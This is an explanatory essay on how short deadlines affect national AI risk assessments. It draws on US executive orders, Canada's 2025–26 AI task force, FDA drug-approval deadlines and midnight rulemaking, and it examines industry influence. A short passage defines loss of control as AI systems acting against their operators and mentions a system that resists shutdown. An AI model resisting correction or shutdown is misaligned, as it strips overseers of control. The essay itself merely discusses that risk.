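# How Short Deadlines Affect the Quality of National AI Risk Assessments

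## What a national AI risk assessment is, and how to measure haste

A national AI risk assessment is a government's account of the harm that artificial intelligence could do to the country. It covers what might go wrong, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and what would reduce it. It can be a separate document or a chapter of a larger one. Governments often want it quickly. In October 2023 President Biden gave US agencies 90 days to assess how AI could harm systems such as water and electricity. President Trump allowed 180 days for a national AI plan in January 2025, and 120 days for a report on AI's risks and opportunities in October 2026. In September 2025 Canada's government announced a 30-day "national sprint" towards a new AI strategy.

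A short deadline can keep an assessment current, since AI changes fast enough for a slow one to describe systems that people have stopped using. But there is some testimony that short deadlines also make assessments worse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, interviewed the agencies that had 90 days, and they called the time limit a significant challenge. Even in this case, the best documented, the deadline was only one of several problems. Most of the agencies also complained of a lack of data, and in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), GAO put much of the blame on incomplete instructions.

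### Four kinds of document

The most familiar kind is the national AI strategy, a government's plan for AI that mostly covers investment, adoption and rules. Canada launched the first in 2017 and updated it in 2022, according to a Canadian Press report on the website of radio station CKOM. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the next version, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026 (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). South Africa's 2026 draft national AI policy is another example.

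A task-force report comes from a temporary group that a government or parliament appoints for the purpose. The House Science Committee (2026) lists one that a bipartisan group of US representatives delivered in December 2024. Task forces vary widely in purpose. According to the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force*, the members of Canada's task force came from industry, academia and civil society and were to consult their networks and make recommendations; the government wrote the strategy itself. The American task force of October 2026, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, consists largely of senior officials, including the vice president and the Treasury secretary, and must produce the report.

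In a sector-by-sector assessment, the agencies that know each of the country's essential services assess the risks to it. Biden's 2023 executive order required nine federal departments and agencies to assess AI risks in 16 sectors, from dams to financial services. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections. Of the four kinds, this is the closest to a pure risk assessment.

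In a scientific review, experts gather evidence for officials who will then decide what to do. The Super Intelligence Force commissioned one at its first official meeting. The president's council of science advisers is to evaluate AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The review can feed into the task force's final report, but only if it is finished within the task force's schedule.

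A strategy need not contain a risk assessment. Its content depends on what the person ordering it asked for, as the American plan of 2025 shows. In the order of 23 January, printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and asked for a plan to achieve this. He did not ask for a risk assessment, and three days earlier he had revoked the 2023 order that included such a request. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) then invited public comment on some twenty topics, including risks. The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for global dominance that the country must win. The plan has a heading on investing in biosecurity, so a strategy can propose a remedy for one danger without weighing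 that danger against others.

A strategy may lack a risk chapter because its writers ran out of time, or because they were answering a different question. In the second case, another two years would have made no difference, so a missing chapter alone doesn't show that the strategy was rushed.

### Risk, likelihood and severity

GAO took its definitions from federal guidance, and they suit most documents of this type. A risk arises from a threat (something that could do harm) and a vulnerability (a weakness that allows the harm). Likelihood is the probability that the threat exploits the vulnerability. Severity, which the auditors call "level of impact", is the size of the harm if it does. The level of risk combines likelihood and severity, so an assessor needs both to work it out.

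For a family whose house stands near a river, the river is the threat and the boiler in the cellar is the vulnerability. If the cellar floods about one year in ten and each flood costs $10,000, the average loss is $1,000 a year. If a fire would cost $300,000 but happens one year in a thousand, the average loss is $300 a year. The fire is thirty times as severe, but the flood is the greater risk, so the family should probably move the boiler before it buys a sprinkler system. If it had considered severity alone, it would have bought the sprinklers first. A government choosing between protecting hospitals' software and protecting the power grid has to make the same calculation with far worse data, and it may have to use rankings such as "high" and "low" instead of percentages.

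Multiplying likelihood by harm works less well for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a national or global scale from, for example, mass-casualty weapons, infrastructure collapse or loss of control of AI. An old dam upstream of the house may be so unlikely to burst that the average yearly loss is only a few dollars, but a burst would destroy the whole town, leaving it unable to absorb the loss. Many people would want the dam inspected however small the average loss is.

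Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them. GAO defines neither catastrophic risk nor loss of control. The closest category in the guidance the agencies received was failures in AI design and implementation, which included "unintended behavior harmful to critical infrastructure". That could cover either a faulty sensor in a water plant or a system that resists shutdown.

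### From the order to publication

A national AI risk assessment has six steps. First, someone sets a deadline, usually in the same directive that sets the question. The government then chooses authors. The authors consult outsiders. They analyze the risks, accepting new findings until a date called the evidence cut-off. Someone then checks the sources and the draft. Finally, the government publishes the result, or circulates it privately if it is sensitive.

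All six steps share the same limited time, so spending longer on one leaves less for the others. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, names three authors for the American plan, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and the secretary of state Marco Rubio. The public consultation opened 14 days after the order and lasted 37 days. That left 130 days to read the comments, write the plan, check it and get it approved. The sector assessments had much less time to spare. The agencies received their guidance on risk categories only in December 2023, with at most 59 days left.

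In practice, governments don't always follow the order in the list. South Africa's communications department published a full draft and then asked for comments, calling the draft "a point of departure" (quoted in UCT Libraries, *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, 2026). The United States asked for ideas before it had a draft.

### Three ways to measure haste

The simplest measure is total time, the number of days from the order to publication, but both the start and end dates can be unclear. The Super Intelligence Force has two possible start dates. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, with a report to follow within 120 days, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, and Gold both start the 120 days on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter. The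 report is due on 1 February 2027 by the earlier date and on 12 February by the later one. The agencies sent their sector assessments to the Department of Homeland Security, so for those assessments the count has to stop at submission.

The consultation window is the number of days during which outsiders can submit views. It is easy to count and compare between countries, but it reveals little about who knew the window was open or whether anyone read the submissions.

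A third measure treats a timeline as compressed if it is much shorter than the one the same government usually keeps or first planned. Canada is the clearest example. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised the new strategy for late 2025, nearly two years earlier than planned. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told the Canadian Press in a report carried by CKOM that 30 days for such an update was "almost unheard of", though he welcomed the urgency. This measure has the advantage of using the government's own estimate of how long the job takes, but the original plan may have allowed more time than necessary.

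The main cases compare as follows, with two slower ones last. The count is a range where the record gives the month but not the day.

| Case | Start | End | Total days | Consultation window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sector assessments, first round | 30 October 2023 (order) | 29 January 2024 (submission deadline) | 91 | not counted |
| US AI Action Plan | 23 January 2025 (order) | 23 July 2025 (publication) | 181 | 37 days (6 February to 15 March 2025) |
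| Canada's strategy | September 2025 (task force announced) | 4 June 2026 (launch) | 247–276 | about 30 days (the "sprint") |
| South Africa's draft policy | not counted | 10 April 2026 (draft published) | not counted | opened 10 April 2026 |
| US Super Intelligence Force | 4 or 15 October 2026 | 1 or 12 February 2027 (due) | 120 | not counted |
| US sector assessments, second round | May 2024 (first briefing) | end of January 2025 (due) | 245–275 | not counted |
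| GAO's audit of the first round | February 2024 | 18 December 2024 (publication) | 293–321 | not counted |

The dates for the Super Intelligence Force come from news reports. The White House published the American plan on 23 July 2025, one day after Trump's 180-day deadline. This date comes from its release of 24 July, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), which refers to the launch as "yesterday".

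Canada looks hasty or unhurried depending on the measure. Its consultation window was the shorter of the two that have a day count, and its schedule was heavily compressed, but its strategy took at least two months longer in total than the American plan. The 30-day sprint was only for gathering advice, so it is wrong to say that Canada wrote its AI strategy in a month. The government finished the strategy in June, at least five months after the date Solomon had promised but more than a year ahead of the original plan.

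The slow cases have limits as comparisons. GAO's auditors reviewed assessments that others had written, which is a different task from writing one. The second round of sector assessments would be a much better comparison because the same agencies had the same task and nearly three times as many days. But Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, days before the assessments were due, so the dates in that row are scheduled dates and don't show that the work was finished.

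### Three suspicions and four questions

People who distrust short deadlines mainly suspect three problems. The first is that haste narrows consultation, because officials with little time ask the people they already know. The second is that it leads officials to cut the analysis of catastrophic risk, where data are scarcest and careful estimates take longest. The third is that it leads to industry drafting, in which text or proposals written by companies enter a government document with little change. Companies have staff and prepared positions on the day a consultation opens, and hurried officials may welcome the help. All three suspicions are plausible, but the day counts alone don't establish any of them. Testing them requires a standard of quality that doesn't depend on speed, which four questions provide.

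To check whether an analysis is complete, reviewers can use GAO's checklist of six activities: documenting the method, identifying where AI is in use, identifying the risks, evaluating their level, identifying remedies, and matching the remedies to the risks. GAO's auditors marked each activity as fully, partially or not addressed. An assessment can pass this test and still be wrong, but one that fails it gives ministers little basis for deciding what to do first.

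Who was heard depends partly on how long the consultation was open. It also depends on who was invited, who replied and whether the authors had time to take the replies into account.

To cover catastrophic risks, an assessment should give some estimate of their likelihood and severity, or explain why it cannot, rather than just mention them. The scope of the American science advisers' review, part of a 120-day process, is encouraging because its three areas come close to the usual list of catastrophic risks. The plan that had 180 days began from an order with no such scope. In these two cases, at least, the instructions seem to matter more than the number of days.

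An assessment can be judged partly by how independent it is of industry. Consulting companies is normal and often necessary, because they hold much of the evidence. Letting them draft the text goes further, and outsiders will find it hard to trace. Everyone who answered the National Science Foundation's request had to include a statement that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution". The finished plan can therefore include borrowed wording without identifying it, and a reader who wants to find it has to compare the plan with the submissions line by line.

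## Setting the deadline, and what drug approval and rulemaking show about it

Officials usually set the deadline for an AI assessment before they know how much work it involves. The best evidence on how such deadlines affect official analysis comes from new drug approvals and US rulemaking, where researchers can compare hurried decisions with unhurried ones.

### Where deadlines come from

The American AI deadlines of 2023 and 2025 came from executive orders, but legislatures and courts set many of the deadlines that researchers have studied. In *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*, Mastrodimos (2023) cites a 1984 hazardous-waste law that gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 44 deadlines, and a court order that gave the Department of Energy two years to remove a ton of plutonium from South Carolina. Agencies and ministers sometimes announce their own deadlines, as Canada's AI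 minister did for the new strategy.

The political calendar also affects deadlines. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers US laws from 1995 to 2014, finds that Congress is more likely to impose deadlines for new rules when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, probably because the majority wants its policies in place before it loses power. A summit can also prompt a deadline, since ministers want something to announce there. After an attack or an epidemic, the deadline depends on how urgent the emergency is.

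The force of a deadline depends on who can enforce it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, Congress can write penalties into a statute, and people affected by a delay can sue to make an agency act. American executive orders normally state that they create no rights that outsiders can enforce in court. When an executive order sets the deadline for an AI assessment, enforcement is therefore usually left to the president.

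### What speaks for a deadline

Delay also causes harm. Wu (2025), writing about statutory deadlines in the *New York University Law Review*, collects judges' warnings about this harm. Companies have to plan around a decision they cannot foresee, and a federal appeals court said in 1980 that delay can deprive both companies and the public of rights and economic opportunities. Delaying an AI risk assessment also causes harm, because hospitals and power companies will keep buying AI systems whether or not the government has assessed the risks.

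Politicians also have a good reason to control the deadline rather than the content. Gersen and O'Connell (2008) point out in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that Congress delegates decisions to agencies because the agencies know more, so it can seldom tell them what to decide, but it can tell them when to decide. Presidents who order an AI risk assessment are in the same position, since they would not need one if they could list the risks themselves.

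Deadlines don't work reliably. In Gersen and O'Connell's data, they sped agencies up only modestly, and according to Mastrodimos, federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* uses Biber's distinction between agencies that are late because they would rather not act and those that are late because they lack time and staff. A deadline can overcome reluctance, but at a short-staffed agency it mostly pulls people off other work that may matter more. A ministry whose main job is to promote AI may well be reluctant to write about its dangers, which is probably the best argument for giving it a deadline.

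### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained about the wait. Congress then passed a law under which manufacturers pay fees that fund more reviewers. In return, the FDA has to review nine out of ten applications on time. The limit was six months for "priority" drugs, which are for conditions that existing drugs treat badly or not at all, and twelve months for the rest. Congress cut the twelve-month limit to ten months in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

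In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals bunched just before these deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data in print. Carpenter then studied the question again with new co-authors, using a dataset covering a longer period that anyone could download.

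Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first examined timing, using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the hazard, the chance that a drug still under review wins approval in that month. For priority drugs with a six-month limit, the hazard was eight times as high in month six as in month four, then fell almost twelvefold by month eight. Before the law set that limit, the hazard in month six had been low. For standard drugs, the peak moved from month twelve to month ten after Congress shortened the limit from twelve months to ten, a shift that is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

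The researchers then followed 337 drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 to 2007, and compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with those approved at any other time. For the deadline drugs, the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.3 times as high, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. Safety alerts were also more common, and manufacturers discontinued particular dosage forms somewhat more often, though the difference in discontinuations was not statistically significant. Withdrawals are rare, so the size of the effect on them is very uncertain. The article's standard error is compatible with odds from about 1.5 to about 32 times as high.

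Difficult drugs may take longer to review and therefore reach the deadline more often, which could also explain the pattern. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, the year and the manufacturer's experience. They also compared the deadline drugs with drugs approved at a similar stage of review before any deadline existed. The pattern held, though they accept that this type of study cannot rule out every hidden difference. The argument with the FDA continued when *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, challenged the 2012 analysis. Nardinelli had already taken part in the 2008 dispute. A review of research on FDA decisions, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, refers cautiously to "a potential link".

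A newer study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoids the problem of difficult drugs by examining the approvals that pile up at the end of a month or a year, when no law requires a decision. A drug's difficulty has no obvious connection with the calendar. The study estimates that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. It also argues persuasively that even if the FDA were too cautious, it would make no sense to relax the standards only for drugs that happen to come up in the last days of December.

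None of this shows that the drug deadlines did more harm than good. Patients got useful medicines sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues allow that the net effect may have been positive. Their more useful finding for other fields is that the damage probably occurs near the end of a review, when officials usually settle the wording of a drug's label and consult outside advisers about difficult cases. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff said they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs had been. The evidence that last-minute drugs were the least likely to do so is weaker, because the result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

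Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to officials' incentives. Everyone can see a missed deadline and the punishment is quick, whereas a badly written label may take years to do harm, and nobody may ever connect the harm with the rush. Under pressure, officials will therefore tend to meet the deadline and put less effort into work that nobody measures.

### Rules from the last months of a presidency

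A national AI risk assessment is a written analysis, not a decision like a drug approval, so American rulemaking is a closer comparison. Agencies that propose a rule with economic effects of $100 million or more have to prepare an economic analysis, which the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, then reviews. Near the end of a presidency, agencies issue a surge of rules, which journalists call "midnight regulations".

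In *Does Haste Make Waste in Regulatory Analysis?*, McLaughlin and Ellig (2010) studied 45 of these large rules, all from 2008, the last full year of George W. Bush's presidency. Each analysis had a score of 0 to 5 on each of twelve criteria, such as whether the agency documented its data, showed that the problem existed and considered alternatives. They counted a rule as "midnight" if OIRA finished reviewing the proposal after 1 June.

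| Type of rule | Number of rules | Average score (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 23 | 26.6 |
| Earlier in 2008 | 22 | 27.8 |
| Budget rules | 15 | 16.9 |
| All other rules | 30 | 32.3 |
| Deadline in a statute | 12 | 22.0 |
| No deadline in a statute | 33 | 29.0 |
| Deadline from a court | 3 | 34.0 |

Midnight rules scored about five points lower than the others, or 19 percent of the average, once McLaughlin and Ellig accounted for budget rules, which set how the government spends or collects money. Budget rules score badly at any time of year, and the published figures imply that they made up ten of the 22 earlier rules but only five of the 23 midnight ones. Before this adjustment, the midnight rules scored hardly worse than the others.

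The same adjustment had the opposite effect for statutory deadlines. The twelve rules with such deadlines scored seven points lower on average, but nine of them were budget rules, and the gap disappeared after the adjustment. Analysis done under a legal deadline can still be good. The best analysis, for a fuel economy rule, scored 43 despite a statutory deadline, and the second best, for a rule on lead in the air, had a court deadline.

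Haste is also a doubtful explanation for the five points. OIRA did not review the midnight rules any faster than the others, and after the adjustment, the length of its review made no difference to the scores. The White House had told agencies to propose by 1 June any rule they wanted to finish under Bush, so many of the later ones had arguably already missed the deadline. *Regulating at Midnight*, a follow-up by Ellig and McLaughlin, allows that outgoing officials may have felt less need to justify rules that the next administration would decide on. It still concludes that the rush appears to have been responsible, but 45 rules and a calendar date are not enough evidence to show that.

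Other studies of this period have mixed findings. Work by Shapiro and Morrall on 109 major rules, cited by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, found that midnight rules had much smaller net benefits. But *In the Midnight Hour* (Balla, 2025) found that the public had relatively generous opportunities to take part when agencies proposed a rule early in a presidential term and finished it at the end. A rule issued in the last week of a term may therefore have been in development for years.

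Shapiro and Morrall also scored about a decade of the EPA's analyses. Porat reports that the analyses were better when the agency and OIRA had spent longer on them. This is the closest thing in the literature to a direct measure of how quality varies with time spent, but a thorough analysis also takes longer to write and read, so it is hard to tell whether the extra time caused the higher quality.

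### Publishing first and asking afterwards

US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they make it final. An "interim final rule" takes effect first, and the agency usually invites comments later. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies working to a deadline were more likely to use interim final rules. Many courts excuse an agency that skips a required procedure when a statute sets the deadline, so an agency that dislikes consultation may have reason to welcome a tight schedule.

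GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), which has the newest figures, found 128 major rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025, and 116 of these were interim final rules. The agencies claimed "good cause" for 82 of them. In 53 cases they said that seeking public comment first would be "impracticable", a word they tend to use when the law leaves them too little time. The Department of Education used it in 2013, for example, when it had to change its student loan rules before a new statute took effect.

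Agencies asked for comments afterwards on 115 of the 116 rules, and when they later issued a revised final rule, they nearly always recorded what they had done with the comments. But in 64 cases no final rule followed, so people who commented on those rules were responding to a decision that the agency had already made and has not yet reopened.

GAO also checked whether the rules came with information on their economic effects. Only 18 of the 55 interim rules on the COVID-19 pandemic did (33 percent), compared with 93 percent of similar rules both before and after the emergency. Much of the gap comes from a single small-business loan program, which accounts for 30 of the rules without this information. Without that program, the pandemic figure would be 18 of 25, or 72 percent, which is still below 93 percent.

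The agencies behind the 93 percent figure had also skipped prior comment, yet nearly all of them reported costs and benefits. So hurried agencies drop some steps before others. They gave up prior consultation, which the law let them postpone, but kept the economic analysis until there was an emergency, when the executive order thatoversees it requires it only "to the extent practicable".

GAO recorded whether the information was present but did not judge its quality. An agency working to a deadline can produce an analysis that does little to inform its decision. Conover and Ellig examined early health care rules under President Obama and early homeland security rules under President Bush, all interim final rules with tight legislative deadlines. They found that the analysis seemed meant to defend the agencies' decisions rather than to guide them. They chose rules that were a president's signature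 priority, so their findings show that this can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

### From approvals and rules to advisory documents

An FDA review ends in approval or rejection, and a rushed approval can put a dangerous drug on the market. An AI assessment doesn't approve anything, and its author can meet a short deadline by handing in a thinner document. The most likely damage is therefore missing analysis rather than a wrong decision, and there will be no equivalent of drug withdrawals to count later. The odds ratios from the drug studies don't apply to AI assessments.

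The incentive to put the deadline ahead of quality probably applies to AI risk assessments too, and it may be stronger there. A minister notices a late report on the day it is due, but a weak one may never cause traceable harm. The FDA also had advantages that a temporary task force lacks. Fees paid for extra staff, and the agency had a chance to learn how to fit the work into the time because it reviewed drugs under the same time limit year after year, while most task forces disband after one report.

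Bunching also takes a different form. It occurs only when several reports share a due date, and the extra work falls on whoever has to read them. Under the 90-day US deadline, the Department of Homeland Security was due to receive assessments for every sector at once.

The rulemaking scores are a better guide because they measure written analysis by criteria that overlap with GAO's checklist for AI assessments. Taken at face value, they suggest a moderate loss of quality, five points out of 60. The gap between budget rules and other rules was more than three times as large. One possible reason, which McLaughlin and Ellig mention, is that OIRA gives budget rules only a nominal review and agencies have learned that nobody expects much of them. If AI assessments are similar, their quality will depend more on what the government expects of them than on their deadlines.

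Short deadlines probably threaten consultation more in AI policy than in rulemaking. US law exempts general statements of policy from the requirement to seek comments first, so the government can usually skip consultation on an AI strategy without having to justify it. Even so, the US government sought public comment on its 2025 AI plan, which suggests that a fixed deadline need not prevent consultation.

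The evidence that deadlines narrow the scope of an analysis is the weakest, since it consists mostly of legal argument and officials' recollections. Porat cites Abbott's theory that an agency with a court deadline will concentrate on whatever the lawsuit was about. If states sue because an efficiency standard for furnaces is too lax, officials will study how strict it should be and may overlook how a new standard would affect competition among manufacturers. Fraas, who spent decades at OIRA, recalled that reviews with court deadlines could cover only a few aspects of a rule. Porat speculates that such narrowing explains why a rule against oil spills also covered dairy farms, whose milk contains animal fat.

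In an AI assessment, the same habit seems likely to lead hurried authors to cover the harms that their instructions name and the ones they already have data on, and to leave out unfamiliar ones, though none of these studies measured this. A simple precaution would be to name the unfamiliar harms in the order that sets the deadline.

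## Who writes the assessment, and how far industry shapes it

Once a government has set a deadline, it has to decide who will write the assessment.

### Choosing the authors

Civil servants are the obvious choice to write the assessment because they know what ministers can pay for and what the law allows. But few of them have worked on advanced AI, so they rely on outsiders for much of the evidence. The White House science office led the work on the American plan of 2025, according to the House Science Committee, and officials also dominate the American task force of 2026.

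A single adviser can work faster because they have nobody to negotiate with, though their contacts, and possibly their investments, then strongly influence the assessment. A task force brings in more points of view, but most of its members have full-time jobs elsewhere. Independent scientists are less likely to gain financially from the result. They also tend to want more time than ministers have.

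Under any of these arrangements, a tight schedule tends to help companies with policy departments. They have often read the evidence, talked to colleagues and settled on a position before the government asks, so they only have to write. Someone starting from scratch has to do all of this and then write before the deadline.

A well-staffed research center also has a head start when deadlines are short, though in AI policy companies probably have the largest one. Taylor Owen, who founded a center on media, technology and democracy at McGill University, was a member of Canada's task force. In his *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* (2026), he says his advice grew out of the center's research and years of public consultation, and he credits its associate director for policy as a collaborator. Most of his proposals would work through amended versions of two earlier bills, on online harms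 and consumer privacy. Nobody could probably have produced that much detail in a month without the earlier work.

### Who sat on Canada's task force

*Carney's haste may make bad AI policy* (Patriquin, 2025) reports that the Canadian government gave its task force 30 days and asked each member for a memo of five to seven pages. "I'm not happy about it," said Ian Rae, a member who runs the cloud company Aptum. Another member feared that the government had already settled its plan and wanted the task force as window dressing. The members took longer than 30 days, and the government published their reports only in early February 2026. The reports came to 348 pages, or about 11 pages each.

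Accounts of the task force's size differ, mainly because it grew. *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders who will help* (Hemmadi, 2025) listed 26 members on 26 September 2025. By 7 October the Canadian Press counted 27, including a public sector union representative. This must be Sarah Ryan of the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), who was not on the first list. On 15 October, 60 Black scholars wrote to the government about the lack of Black members, as Afowork recounts in *Without Black Voices, Canada's AI Strategy Is Already Broken*. The government then added a Black law student. The official list now has 28 names, and the only law student is Doyin Adeyemi of the University of Toronto.

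Members of Canada's AI task force submitted 32 reports, the figure given by the industry ministry, ISED, in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, from the technology news site BetaKit, explains that some members appear to have sent more than the government asked for. AI Governance Tracker's *Government of Canada launches 30-day AI Sprint and AI Strategy Task Force* incorrectly lists 28 reports and 40 members.

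The official list shows each member's job and which of eight themes they belong to. The breakdown below groups the 28 members by main employer.

| Theme | Companies and investors | Business and start-up groups | Universities | Other nonprofits and unions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Adoption | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Commercialization | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
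| Scaling and investment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Safe AI and public trust | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Education and skills | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Security | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| All themes | 12 (43%) | 3 (11%) | 8 (29%) | 5 (18%) | 28 |

Companies and business groups supplied 15 of the 28 members, or 54 percent. Before the two additional members joined, they had 15 of 26, or 58 percent.

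Some of these classifications are debatable. The official list describes Cari Covent as an adviser and "technology executive", but she counts here as a company member because BetaKit gives her employer as Microsoft. Ajay Agrawal is a professor, but he also founded the start-up program Creative Destruction Lab and co-founded Intrepid Growth Partners. Marc Etienne Ouimette chairs a nonprofit, but Hemmadi lists him as the founder of a firm called Cardinal Policy and a former head of AI policy at Amazon's cloud business. Counting Agrawal and Ouimette as business members would raise the business share to 61 percent. Some members previously worked outside industry. Shelly Bruce, now at a think tank, used to run Canada's signals intelligence agency, and Garth Gibson, now at a data storage company, used to run one of the country's public AI institutes.

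The membership is more lopsided by theme than in total. Nine of the ten members who worked on adoption, commercialization and scaling came from companies or business groups, and the tenth was Agrawal. Nobody from a union, a rights group or an ordinary university department had a formal say on those themes. On safety and public trust, three of the four members came from universities, and the fourth was Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models.

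### The criticism and the defense

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected early, writing in *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy* that the task force seemed "clearly skewed towards rapid adoption and deployment of AI technologies". She pointed out that it had no experts on labor or the environment, and that only three of the original 26 members were to work on safety and trust. The headcount supports her criticism, although the government later filled one of those gaps by adding Ryan and brought the safety group to four by adding Adeyemi.

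Even some people who liked the process shared the concern. Joel Blit, the economist who welcomed its urgency, said in the Canadian Press report carried by CKOM that the membership seemed weighted towards industry. CUPE (2025) thanked the minister for including one of its staff but complained that the membership appeared to favor "commercial or institutional interests".

Scassa also objected that the task force's consultations would leave few public records. The government told members to "consult their networks", which she thought sounded "a lot like insider networking". Because members were private citizens, their conversations were unlikely to produce documents that anyone could request under Canada's Access to Information Act. A task force member who phoned a former colleague for ideas would probably leave no record, whereas a civil servant's meeting with a lobbyist may leave a calendar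 entry and a note.

BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force* reports that Solomon defended the tight timeline as a way to avoid outdated policy, said that government suffers from "committee-itis", and described the group as balanced in "all sorts of ways". A spokesperson called it diverse across sectors and regions. That is true, but a group can include every sector and still have a majority from one, so it doesn't answer the complaint.

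The reports themselves are a better defense. Michael Geist, another Ottawa law professor, had expected little from a group that had so little time and lacked so many perspectives. After reading the reports, he concluded in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) that the members had taken the job seriously and given candid advice. Patriquin found one member who called a government-funded deal between Cohere and an American cloud company "dumb, dumb". The government also published every report in full, which Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, praised and argued should become standard practice. The members' private conversations remain unrecorded, but anyone can now compare their advice with what the government did.

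### How to test for industry drafting

When most members come from business, industry has an opportunity to shape the text, but this doesn't show that industry drafted it. Four kinds of evidence can help establish whether it did.

The easiest way to trace industry influence is to compare companies' submissions with the final text. A copied sentence is strong evidence, and a shared unusual detail, such as an unexpected figure or a mistake, is nearly as strong. A shared idea is weak evidence because many people may have had it. The comparison should also cover what the government had said before the submissions arrived, and count the requests that failed as well as those that succeeded, because otherwise it is easy to find a match for almost any company.

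Declared interests show who stood to gain, and meeting logs show who had access and when, but neither shows what anyone said or wrote. Released correspondence can, especially if it includes a draft with a company's edits, but it takes the longest to obtain and usually comes long after the assessment has taken effect.

Canada shows how these tests can mislead. In November 2025 Patrick Pichette, a partner at the investment firm Inovia Capital, advised the government to declare and support national AI champions such as Cohere. Inovia had jointly led a funding round for Cohere that September, the same month Pichette joined the task force. The official list includes his firm's name but not its stake in Cohere. In October 2026 the government announced that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, in a round whose named investors also included Inovia. By then Pichette was running a new federal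 agency for digital services.

Members of Parliament questioned Pichette about this on 19 November 2026, as McIntyre (2026) reported in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*. He said he had known about the investment talks before he took the government job, but had played no part in Inovia's latest investment. CP24's *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026) reported that he had sat on Cohere's board from 2025 until September 2026. He told the MPs that he had since "cut all ties". His Inovia holdings were to go into a blind trust, and another official would handle decisions about Cohere.

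There is little reason to think that Pichette's memo caused the investment in Cohere, although he had a financial interest and the investment matched his declared proposal. The government was already supporting the company. In early October 2025, before Pichette had sent in his advice, Patriquin was reporting complaints about C$240 million in federal money for Cohere's computing. When the government launched the task force, it also named one of the eight themes "Scaling our champions and attracting investment". Its list of questions for members included how Canada could get "more and stronger AI industrial champions", which was the question Pichette was answering. The official list should still have mentioned his conflict of interest.

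People outside companies also gave self-interested advice. According to BetaKit's summaries, Michael Bowling, who holds a federally funded AI chair, recommended expanding the AI chairs program. Gail Murphy of the University of British Columbia asked for one or two new research hubs, including in British Columbia. Sonia Sennik, who runs Creative Destruction Lab, wanted the government to "supercharge" networks like it. They may well be right, since they know their own programs best. A government should expect such advice when it asks people about their own field, and a short schedule makes it more likely because members have little time to study other fields.

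The final strategy's approach to regulation does not clearly favor business advice. Geist (2026), in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, reported that the government planned no AI-specific regulation and would rely on measures such as updated privacy rules. That suits Daniel Debow, chair of the business-backed group Build Canada, who had asked for "clear and lightweight" rules and no return of the AI bill that failed under the previous government. But Owen, an academic who wants much stronger oversight, had also argued that Canada could begin with existing frameworks, including privacy as one of the two he named, instead of a general AI law. The members whose advice the government did not follow were Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, who proposed an independent regulator and risk tiers like those in the EU's AI law, and Adeyemi, who wanted "no go areas" for high-risk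 uses.

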